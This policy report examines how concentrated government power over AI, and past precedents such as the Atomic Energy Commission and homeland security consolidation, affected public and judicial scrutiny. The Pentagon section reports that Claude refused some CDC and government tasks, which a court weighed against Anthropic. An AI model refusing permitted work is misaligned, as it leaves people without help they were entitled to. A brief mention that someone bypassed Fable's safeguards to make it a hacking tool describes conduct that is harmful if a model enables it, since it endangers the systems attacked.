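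Members of Congress were also relying on public accounts. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces. They asked what tests supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the flaw, and who could restore access. They offered to hold a classified session if necessary. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who each introduced an AI bill in July, were among the signers.

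According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee the following month that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. A second agency might have asked for the test results before agreeing, and would then have had a copy.

### How the order ended

Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June but reserved the right to change the list and the terms (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026)). The commitment on future releases may matter long after the order, and no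 judge examined how the government obtained it.

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the June order after its developers in Canada lost access to Anthropic's Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export act. Anthropic never sued over the order and was not a party to Legion's case. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic responded to the suit by saying it was "grateful to the administration". *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case within about a week of the order's withdrawal. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

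Legion would have struggled to continue a lawsuit. Federal courts dismiss a case as moot once the person suing has received everything they asked for. The US government (2026) invoked this rule in an unrelated case this summer. Courts make an exception when the government could easily do the same thing again, as the Supreme Court did in 2024 for a man whom the FBI had removed from the no-fly list after he sued. Lutnick's reservation in the 26 June letter might have helped Legion make the same argument, but a small company has little reason to pay for a lawsuit about a product it can use again.

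### Secrecy and its critics

David Beier, a managing director at Bay City Capital, and Mark MacCarthy object to the order in a Brookings Institution commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026). They call the export power a "black box" and fear that any administration with this power would ignore a new AI law whenever the law was inconvenient. They want Congress to hold export orders to the same standards as other AI regulation.

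The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would do some of this, but it covers only imminent catastrophes. In June, Lutnick gave the risk of foreign military use as his reason, so the clause might well not have stopped him.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June order made the government's supposedly voluntary testing programme compulsory in practice, because other developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. It also warns, as a hypothetical, that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. It proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

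The government's national security argument has some merit. If a flaw really let people turn Fable into a hacking tool, publishing the evidence could have taught attackers how to do it. Commerce also had to act quickly, because the model was already in public use. Both are good reasons to keep the technique secret for a few weeks, but weaker reasons to withhold the legal basis, the names of the agencies consulted or the criteria for lifting the order. Neither explains why a judge couldn't have read the evidence in private.

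### What the Pentagon dispute revealed

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which can bar a supplier from defence work, or might use a different law to compel it to supply Claude.

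On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, relying on two statutes. Challenges under one, section 3252 of the military code, follow the ordinary Administrative Procedure Act process, so Anthropic sued in California. Challenges under the other, the supply chain act, go to the D.C. Circuit.

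Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a slim record in which a four-page memorandum contained the government's whole rationale. Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, had written it after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The lawsuit also brought out other facts:

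- The record identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, three days after the public announcement.
- The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It backed away from its claim that Anthropic could enter deployed systems through a back door.
- Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been exchanging draft contract language for three months. After the announcement, the Pentagon still told Anthropic that they were "very close".

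Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and violated section 3252 and the APA. She rejected the company's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the supply chain act by two votes to one. Section 3252 requires a threat from an adversary, but the supply chain act covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, and that the law didn't require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges interpreted "manipulate" for themselves and still ruled against Anthropic, so the independent judgment that *Loper Bright* requires doesn't necessarily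 favour a company.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the judges' concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage, not to punish a US company that was open about its restrictions.

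The split shows that a second court can give the public another account of a dispute. Lin treated Claude's 2025 refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem that Anthropic had promptly helped to solve. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals of government tasks in the Pentagon's favour, even though Anthropic had later resolved them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). If every challenge had gone to the D.C. Circuit, the public would have had only that court's account and the dissent. By mid-November, Anthropic was contesting the ruling, and contractors still had to comply with the designation.

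### Concentration or the choice of law

| Government action | Who decided | Route to court | What came out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation under section 3252 | Hegseth | Ordinary APA lawsuit | The record, emails and government concessions | Anthropic won |
| Designation under the supply chain act | Hegseth | D.C. Circuit only | A majority opinion and a dissent on the Pentagon's evidence | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |
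| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick | Constitutional and *ultra vires* claims only | A leaked letter and competing public statements | Withdrawn after 18 days, no ruling |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Administration officials | Probably none, since OpenAI agreed | OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI limited the release |

A single official made each of the first three decisions, yet the courts saw a great deal in two of the cases and almost nothing in the third. Which legal power the official used therefore explains more of the difference than concentration does. Time also mattered, because Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban, and on that timetable the June order would have ended long before a judge decided anything.

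The European Union also combines a single authority with judicial review. Only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. If the Commission imposes a fine, the judges can change the amount.

Concentration can still weaken judicial review indirectly. An official who holds several powers can choose the one that courts examine least. A developer that depends on the same official for every future release has a good reason not to sue. Anthropic fought the Pentagon after losing its business there, but it negotiated with Commerce while it needed Lutnick's permission to bring its models back. It probably had other reasons, since negotiating was quicker and the law was less favourable. If one office held all federal powers over AI, more companies would have to decide, as Anthropic did in June, whether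 to sue an official whose permission they needed.

### If the agency had to go to court first

In both disputes the government acted first, and someone else had to take the matter to court. Congress could instead have the government go to court first. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, if a private verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the idea of independent verifiers, describes this in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Anthropic has also proposed requiring a court order.

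US competition law already works much like this. In 2023 the FTC needed a federal judge's order to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard while the agency challenged the deal. The judge heard five days of evidence, largely in public, and refused to grant it. The FTC was a single agency with a strong view of the case, but it had to show its evidence, and Microsoft could answer it. The process also harmed Microsoft, because exhibits it had meant to keep secret accidentally became public and revealed its plans for new consoles.

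If Lutnick had needed a court order on 12 June, government lawyers could have asked for a temporary restraining order that evening, with a sworn statement from whoever had bypassed Fable's safeguards. A judge can grant such an order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. Unless the judge extended it, the order would have run out on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls. By then Anthropic would probably have had a chance to contest the evidence. The public might have seen only a censored filing, but it would have known that the case existed and what law the government relied on.

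The delay would have been hours, which could still matter if attackers were already using the flaw. Congress could allow an emergency order that expires unless a judge confirms it within a few days. A greater difficulty is that few judges could assess a claim about an AI model's hacking abilities without help, and many would defer to the only agency with the expertise.

A court order also protects less when nobody argues against the government. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears most requests for national security surveillance in secret, with only government lawyers present. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the government's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court's judges had approved. An AI developer would at least know about the order against it and could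 tell the judge what the agency had left out.

Officials who find court orders troublesome may rely more on informal requests. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the administration asked it to. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want this kind of government access process to become permanent, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). A rule requiring a judge to approve government orders wouldn't have applied, since the government hadn't issued one.

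## What did the Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly do to scrutiny?

From 1947 until January 1975, one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), built America's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and, once companies began to build reactors, decided whether those reactors were safe. Congress monitored it mainly through a single committee. The AEC is probably the closest American precedent for centralised oversight of a new and dangerous technology. Lawsuits, hearings and histories have since revealed a good deal about what its officials knew while they were reassuring the public.

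### The settlement of 1946

After the bombing of Hiroshima, the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. President Harry Truman supported it, then privately withdrew his support because the bill gave the new agency's administrator broad authority and made him hard to remove. Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote the alternative that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a civilian commission of five members whom the president could dismiss.

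Members of Congress knew how much power they were giving the Atomic Energy Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* quotes Representative Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, who described colleagues as torn between dislike of the AEC's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without it.

The 1946 act also reversed the usual rule on secrecy, under which a document is open unless an official decides to classify it. Information about making atomic weapons, producing nuclear material or using it for power was "Restricted Data" from the moment it existed until the commission decided that publishing it was safe.

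At first the AEC had hardly any nuclear industry to regulate, because the government owned the nuclear material and the plants that made it. In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under AEC licences. The commission then had to help the industry grow and also decide when a plant was too dangerous to build.

### A committee with real powers

The 1946 act set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it, and it could send bills to the floor of both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that power, and the AI committees that Democrats have discussed may not get it. The AEC had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed", so officials were supposed to volunteer information.

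The committee's other powers made this duty hard to ignore. It had about 20 staff when most committees could employ four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow AEC staff. From 1951, the AEC had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave Congress a chance to block them. (The Supreme Court ended vetoes of this kind in 1983.) The AEC also came to need the committee's annual bill before it could spend money, at first only for construction and, from 1963, for all its activities. If the House and Senate passed different versions of that bill, committee members reconciled them.

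Committee members used these powers. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958, also advised President Dwight Eisenhower, and he withheld some information, arguing that disclosing it would breach the confidentiality of that advice. Clinton Anderson, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, fought him over this. Strauss declined a second term, and the committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after he promised to run the AEC the way its members wanted. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought the committee had made executive privilege "almost meaningless" in its field.

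The rest of Congress gained much less. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri, had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. When his Foreign Relations subcommittee asked about weapons overseas, the military refused to answer. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. According to the Congressional Research Service, he was also shocked by how closely the committee worked with the AEC and the Pentagon.

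The committee grew close to the AEC because nearly all its members shared the agency's aim of expanding nuclear power. In the 1950s they often pressed a cautious AEC to move faster. They also helped shape its decisions in advance, so investigating those decisions later would have meant partly investigating themselves. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 of "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

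Green and Rosenthal found that the commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy settled many important questions in private, and that other members of Congress then received a single proposal on a subject few of them understood. By 1974 Hosmer was backing a bill to require the committee to report to all of Congress every year, because many members felt they were not told enough.

### The Utah sheep

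In the spring of 1953 the AEC carried out 11 nuclear tests in the Nevada desert. The federal judge who twice heard the resulting case found that 11,710 sheep had been grazing in the area where the fallout landed (Christensen, 1982, *Bulloch v. United States*). That spring and summer, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died.

Four veterinarians working for the government were among the first to investigate the deaths. At least three initially thought radiation had contributed, and the fourth would not rule it out. In January 1954 the AEC nevertheless announced that radioactivity was not responsible. Two other federal agencies, the Public Health Service and the Bureau of Animal Industry, concurred, but Utah's health department reviewed the report and did not.

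When the owners sued in 1955, they didn't know how much relevant research the AEC already had. Researchers at Hanford, an AEC site in Washington state, had been feeding radioactive iodine to sheep. A 1952 report by one of them, Leo Bustad, described lambs that were stillborn, or undersized and too weak to stand and nurse. A Public Health Service veterinarian had described the Utah lambs in very similar terms. But when Bustad compared the two groups for the government, he cited his lamb report without discussing it and wrote that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen in the experiments.

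Meanwhile, Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped the government's lawyers, tried to change the dissenters' minds. He spent three hours with one, Robert Veenstra, after writing that he did not want to go into the case "divided within our own Corps". He sent another, Robert Thompsett, a model letter withdrawing Thompsett's earlier opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes. The owners' lawyers asked in writing whether anyone involved in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report. The government answered that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed.

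Judge Christensen ruled against the sheep owners in 1956. He thought the government had been negligent in monitoring the tests, but its experts overwhelmingly denied that radiation had killed the sheep. When the owners' lawyer alleged a cover-up, Christensen found it hard to believe that scientists would mislead a court about a danger to people as well as animals.

Congressional investigations revived the case. In 1979, committees studying the effects of fallout on people released previously secret documents. Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst, recalculated the radiation doses for the committees and concluded that fallout had killed sheep. The title of the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *The forgotten guinea pigs* (1980) refers to the people exposed to the tests.

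The owners returned to court, and in 1982 Christensen ruled that the government had committed fraud on the court. He threw out his earlier judgment and ordered a new trial. He wrote that the AEC and its associates had "enjoyed a virtual monopoly of knowledge" compared with the owners, their lawyers and the court. He found no broad conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. In his view, officials had wanted to protect the weapons tests from lawsuits and hostile public opinion.

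An appeals court reversed Christensen in 1985 by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Bulloch v. United States*, Seth (1985) concluded that the owners had been able to get everything they needed in 1956, including the veterinarians' early reports and references to the Hanford work. He wrote that all the Hanford data was public by 1953, whereas Christensen had found that Bustad did not publish a complete report until 1957. The majority also accepted the experts' argument that the two groups of sheep differed because iodine damaged the Hanford ewes' thyroids, while the Utah ewes' thyroids looked normal. The witnesses accused of applying pressure denied it.

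Judge Monroe McKay dissented. The majority had asked whether the owners could have found the lamb report with more effort, but he argued that this didn't matter if the government had tried to make finding it less likely. He also thought that the appeal judges should not have replaced the trial judge's view of the witnesses with their own.

The reversal left the 1982 finding with no legal force, so accounts of the case that stop in 1982 are misleading. It is still unclear whether fallout killed the sheep, since two scientists from other laboratories recalculated the doses and disagreed with Knapp. But even on the majority's account, the owners' best evidence was in research that the defendant had paid for, and the way to find it was through a reference in the defendant's own report. The owners had no laboratory of their own, and the carcasses had been destroyed before the first investigators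 arrived.

### The accident study that stayed in the files

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of what a severe reactor accident might do. The Joint Committee had asked for it while Congress was deciding how to insure nuclear plants. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Experts polled for the study put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, though the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Time magazine later wrote that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

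The committee asked for an update in 1964. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls this "a major mistake", because the AEC had made it a priority to refute the old figures and the new ones were worse. Reactors had grown, so they held more radioactive material that could escape.

The AEC tried to show that such an accident was very unlikely. One contractor, who had little operating experience to go on, could say only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that could mean two a year. Even the pessimistic estimate from a second method implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless, and the commission published nothing.

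Officials' hesitation was understandable. They had a frightening figure for the damage but no credible figure for its likelihood, and they expected newspapers to print the damage figure alone. But they had faced almost the same problem in 1957, when they published anyway and explained the uncertainty.

WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, puts the update's worst case at up to 45,000 deaths. It says that the AEC "covered up these results for 8 years" because it feared opposition to new reactors. Wellock writes that the update "was not secret", but that the AEC refused to give it to anti-nuclear groups and then to Mike Gravel, a Democratic senator from Alaska. Both accounts could be true if officials declined to release a report that had never been classified. According to WISE International, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, forced its publication in 1973 with a Freedom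 of Information Act request, which would have been harder to win if the report had been classified.

The Joint Committee had commissioned the update and had a legal right to know the results, but it didn't publish them either. Gravel did not sit on that committee, and his request failed. To placate him, the AEC promised a completely new study. This became the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first serious attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor accident.

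### Calvert Cliffs and the cooling hearings

The AEC's monopoly first weakened through a general environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions and publish the results. The AEC applied the law narrowly. Its licensing boards could ignore environmental effects other than radiation unless someone raised them, and the agency delayed applying the new rules to many plants already in progress.

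Opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, sued the AEC. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit held that the AEC's interpretation made "a mockery of the Act" and ordered the agency to weigh the environmental costs itself. The commission did not fight the ruling further. President Richard Nixon appointed new commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment, including the economist James Schlesinger as chairman.

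The Calvert Cliffs ruling obliged the AEC to write a public report for each plant, which other agencies could then criticise. The AEC left the worst accidents out of these reports because it judged them too unlikely to matter. According to Wellock, the new Environmental Protection Agency, which had its own interest in radiation, pressed the AEC to support that claim with more than its own judgement.

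An argument over emergency cooling followed within months. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, emergency pumps are supposed to flood the core with water before it melts. Experts had realised in 1966 that a molten core might break through the containment building, so the pumps had become the main protection against disaster. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and opened a public hearing on them in January 1972, partly so that opponents would stop raising the matter in one licensing case after another.

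The hearing's formal arrangements favoured the AEC. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, note that the board consisted of the commission's own employees. The AEC's regulatory staff took part, along with all four American reactor manufacturers and 18 utilities. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who reviewed reactors for the AEC, told Schlesinger in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972) that the public should receive its advice only as written consensus reports. That would have kept any individual member's doubts out of the hearing.

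Sixty citizens' groups had formed an opposing coalition that could cross-examine witnesses. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) quotes Daniel Ford, one of the coalition's leaders, telling the board in August 1972 that it had been "personally astonishing" to see how many people held a position quite different from the AEC's official one. Several of these people worked on the AEC's staff or in its laboratories. Opponents also accused the commission of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it.

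Articles in the journal *Science* alleged that the AEC division developing new reactors had taken money from safety research on existing ones and had forbidden its researchers to speak directly to the regulatory staff. If so, even regulators inside the agency that held the evidence could not directly question the engineers who had produced it.

The hearing ended in July 1973 after about six months of sessions, and the AEC adopted stricter rules that December. The AEC had set up and staffed the hearing itself, and through it the public learned of the engineers' doubts within about two years of the Idaho tests.

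### The end of the monopoly

By then even some members of the Joint Committee were talking about breaking up the AEC. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished it. A new five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing, and weapons and energy research went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The same month, the House assigned another of its committees to review civilian nuclear programmes.

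The Joint Committee outlived the AEC by less than three years. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and the House took away its power to handle legislation in January 1977. OpenJurist dates the law repealing the committee's founding provisions to 20 September 1977. Congress kept the duty to inform but extended it to more committees. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* (2020) requires the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep every committee with jurisdiction over them "fully and currently informed".

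### Which part of the arrangement did the damage?

Four features of the AEC could each have limited scrutiny without the others: authority was concentrated in one agency, the agency had two conflicting missions, its work was secret by default, and a single friendly committee oversaw it. Critics often blame the concentration of authority.

| Episode | What insiders knew | Classified? | How outsiders learned | Delay |
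|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah sheep | Hanford lamb results by 1952; veterinarians' doubts from June 1953 | Some of the files | Congressional hearings in 1979 | Up to 26 years, though the appeals court thought the key data was public in 1953 |
| WASH-740 update | Worse casualty estimates by 1965 | No | FOIA request in 1973 | 8 years |
| Emergency cooling | Failed tests in 1970–71 and engineers' doubts | No | Cross-examination at a public hearing from 1972 | About 2 years |

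Default secrecy is the easiest of these to test because it varied across the episodes. It can't explain why the WASH-740 update went unpublished, since nobody had classified it. An agency may be able to withhold an awkward report just by refusing requests for it. Secrecy probably lengthened the delay in the sheep case. But attitudes to government also changed between the 1950s and the 1970s, and three episodes are too few to separate the effect of that change from the effect of secrecy.

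The conflict of missions has the most direct support. In each episode, the information the AEC did not release would have hurt a programme it was trying to advance, whether weapons testing or reactor licensing. Christensen inferred that protecting the programme was the motive in the sheep case, although the appeals court rejected his finding of fraud. The history can't show how much a pure regulator would have disclosed, because the AEC was never one. Its successor had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet critics still accused it of being too close to the industry.

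The evidence against having only one agency is weaker than it first appears, because other federal agencies also examined the sheep deaths and agreed with the AEC's conclusion. One Public Health Service veterinarian recorded his reservations in an internal report that outsiders did not see. But these agencies relied mostly on the AEC's measurements and laboratories, so their agreement added little. The Environmental Protection Agency was more useful in the 1970s because it had its own reasons to ask questions and did not share the AEC's goals.

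The 1974 split left one federal body in charge of reactor safety, with the same exclusive authority. Federal courts had ruled in 1971 and 1972 that Minnesota could not set stricter radiation limits for a reactor than the AEC had, and the new commission inherited that protection from state rules. It was still more open than the AEC, since it held meetings under the Sunshine Act and answered to several congressional committees. A single regulator can therefore operate fairly openly, but it is harder to credit the split for that openness, because Congress strengthened FOIA and passed the Sunshine Act in the same few years, after the Watergate scandal.

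The Joint Committee's effect on scrutiny is the hardest part to judge. It obtained more information from the executive branch than almost any other committee has, and it shared some of that with the public. The 1957 accident study existed because members had asked for it, and the same year a subcommittee under Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, held public hearings on fallout. But when the committee chose not to press a point, nobody else in Congress had the information to do so. Two years after the Joint Committee was abolished, other committees held the hearings that reopened the sheep case.

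That doesn't establish that several committees would have done better in 1953. The AEC and the military might have told them all nothing, just as the military told Symington's subcommittee nothing. The legal duty to inform was also not enough on its own. The Congressional Research Service points out that the intelligence committees have had the same "fully and currently informed" language since the 1970s, yet the 9/11 Commission still called intelligence oversight dysfunctional. The Joint Committee got answers because it also controlled the AEC's money, its appointments and many of its decisions. Those powers drew its members into running the programme, which may be why they stopped questioning it.

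### How frontier AI differs

The AEC did much of the dangerous work itself, so when it hid a problem it was often protecting itself. Private companies develop frontier AI, so their overseer starts out knowing less than they do and learns most of what it knows from them. The overseer could still hide a company's failure, but it may be just as likely never to hear of it. If Congress copied the AEC's 1946 reporting duty word for word, it would learn only what the overseer knew and would miss anything the companies had withheld.

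The reactor episodes are therefore a better comparison than the weapons tests, because private manufacturers and utilities built the plants and the AEC licensed them. But even with reactors, the government had large laboratories that could test a manufacturer's claims, and CAISI has nothing comparable.

Private development also makes some kinds of secrecy harder. No law treats AI research as secret from the moment it exists. A company can publish its model's failures, and an employee who describes one may break a contract but usually doesn't break the law on atomic secrets. Millions of people use the models and can see some of the faults. The Utah ranchers, by comparison, could see that their lambs were dying but could not measure the radioactivity in what the ewes had eaten. But the WASH-740 update came out through a FOIA request, and FOIA doesn't apply to a company's own files.

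The conflict between promotion and regulation persists even when the government doesn't build the technology itself. The Commerce Department supports American exports and, through CAISI, tests models, while the Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of China's. An official may therefore soften a finding to protect a company's prospects, much as AEC officials tried to protect the reactor programme.

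Lawsuits over AI would also work differently. The sheep owners had to sue the agency that held the evidence, and its experts became the main witnesses against them. Someone harmed by an AI system would usually sue the developer. The overseer's files could then serve as an independent check on the company's account, but only if the overseer had run its own tests and a court could make it hand over the results.

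## What happened when homeland security, bank supervision and Japanese nuclear safety were consolidated?

The Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear safety from its first day, so nobody can check whether Americans would have learned more under a more dispersed system. Three later consolidations replaced older arrangements, which allows a rough comparison of before and after. The United States put homeland security under a White House adviser in 2001 and then under a department. Japan gave nuclear safety to one commission in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks.

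### The adviser who would not testify

President George W. Bush announced an Office of Homeland Security nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to lead it. Ridge had to coordinate more than 40 agencies. Because he was an assistant to the president, he did not need Senate confirmation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2004).

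The agencies stayed where they were and their heads continued to testify, so Congress lost no witnesses. But it could not publicly question the person responsible for making the agencies work together.

That became a dispute in spring 2002, when Bush asked for $38 billion for domestic security. Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Ted Stevens, its senior Republican, invited Ridge to explain the request. Ridge declined an informal invitation and then two formal ones, dated 15 March and 4 April. Fox News' *Byrd Renews Effort for Ridge to Testify* reports that the White House argued Ridge only advised Bush and had no operational or budgetary authority. When a reporter asked who oversaw Ridge, Bush's press secretary answered that the president oversees any adviser whom the Senate has not confirmed, according to a White House transcript (2002).

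The White House had a reasonable argument, since presidents have long invoked executive privilege to keep their closest aides from testifying before committees, and cabinet members were available to answer for their own departments. Ridge also briefed members privately. In May he took questions from about a dozen senators at the invitation of Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, according to The Washington Times (2002).

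Byrd and Stevens rejected private briefings as a substitute for testimony at a formal hearing. In a letter quoted by FindLaw, they called the refusal to testify "a major departure from the Senate's traditions". A senator may learn just as much from a briefing, but it leaves no public transcript to cite if a witness later changes their story.

The claim that Ridge only gave advice was also doubtful. At his first press conference he said that if he found a gap in the country's defences, "I make the call". He got a Coast Guard cutter to stay longer to guard New York's harbour. The Congressional Research Service also credits him with moving money so that the Postal Service could quickly buy equipment to irradiate mail that might contain anthrax.

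Jay Clayton's instruction to Anthropic over the visa applications raises a similar problem, since in both cases an official got something done by asking, without formal authority over the matter. Clayton is easier to question than Ridge was, because committees can call him in his confirmed role as intelligence director. He could still decline to discuss his work as head of the White House task force.

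Congress tried to use its control of funding to get Ridge to testify. Ernest Istook, an Oklahoma Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that funded the president's own offices. After Ridge refused to appear, that funding came under threat, and he offered the subcommittee an informal meeting. The threat got members some information but no public testimony.

Congress had faced a similar problem during the Second World War. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt created an Office of War Mobilization by executive order and put James Byrnes in charge of it. People regarded Byrnes as second only to the president on domestic matters. In 1944 Congress replaced the office with a statutory one whose director needed Senate confirmation, reportedly because Byrnes had so rarely testified before its committees.

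### Testimony before the law changed

Ridge probably lost influence as well as goodwill through his refusals. The Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him, and a New York Times editorial argued that he had lost such disputes partly because he had no supporters in Congress. On 23 April 2002 a small group of White House officials, including Ridge, secretly began drafting a plan for a homeland security department. Bush announced the plan on 6 June.

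On 20 June Ridge testified at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002). He was still an unconfirmed presidential adviser, with the same legal grounds for refusing as in March. He most likely testified this time because Bush now needed Congress to pass a bill and wanted Ridge to argue for it. His public testimony therefore resumed for political reasons, several months before any statute provided for it.

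The Homeland Security Act, which Bush signed on 25 November, made that change more durable. It brought all or part of 22 agencies into one department, whose secretary the Senate had to confirm. The Senate confirmed Ridge in January 2003. A secretary who runs programmes and spends money has a much weaker claim to confidentiality than a personal adviser does, and the committees, which numbered in the dozens in this case, can reasonably expect him to appear.

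### The secrecy rule in the 2002 act

The same act reduced the information the public could obtain. Companies own most of the country's power lines, chemical plants and communications networks. The government wanted them to report weaknesses in these facilities and networks, but companies feared that competitors, plaintiffs or terrorists would get the reports through FOIA. Section 214 of the act therefore exempts from FOIA information about critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives the department with a written request for protection.

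OpenJurist's *Part B*, which reproduces the statute, shows that the exemption also covers the company's identity. Officials who knowingly disclose protected information can go to prison for up to a year. If the department shares the information with a state, people can't get it through the state's records law. If a company submitted the information in good faith, no one can use it in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, so the rule restricts the courts as well as journalists.

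The rule applied only to information companies gave to the new department, not to anything officials obtained independently, according to the Department of Justice's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003). A journalist could still ask another agency for its own records about a plant. The act also lets officials give protected information to congressional committees and the GAO.

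Critics doubted that companies needed the exemption. Under a 1992 D.C. Circuit decision, FOIA already protected commercial information that a company volunteered, as long as the company did not normally release it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* explains that the Senate had drafted a narrower exemption, but Congress adopted the House's version in full. Congress could have created the department and its Senate-confirmed secretary with less secrecy.

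The Homeland Security Act clearly improved scrutiny by legislators, who gained an official to question at hearings and kept their access to companies' reports. Its effect on public scrutiny is harder to judge. People learned more about plans and spending from televised hearings, but someone living beside a chemical plant could no longer use FOIA to find out what weaknesses it had voluntarily reported. We don't know how much that person lost, because the company might never have reported the weaknesses without the promise of secrecy. AI developers could likewise argue for an exemption on the grounds that they might not report weaknesses without one.

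### The department's lawyers and the auditors

The new department was also slow to answer the auditors who work for Congress. Norman Rabkin, who managed the GAO's work on homeland security and justice, described the problem to a House subcommittee in *Department of Homeland Security* (Rabkin, 2007). At most agencies, GAO staff asked the officials who ran a programme for a document and often received it on the spot. At Homeland Security, a 2004 directive set up a longer route:

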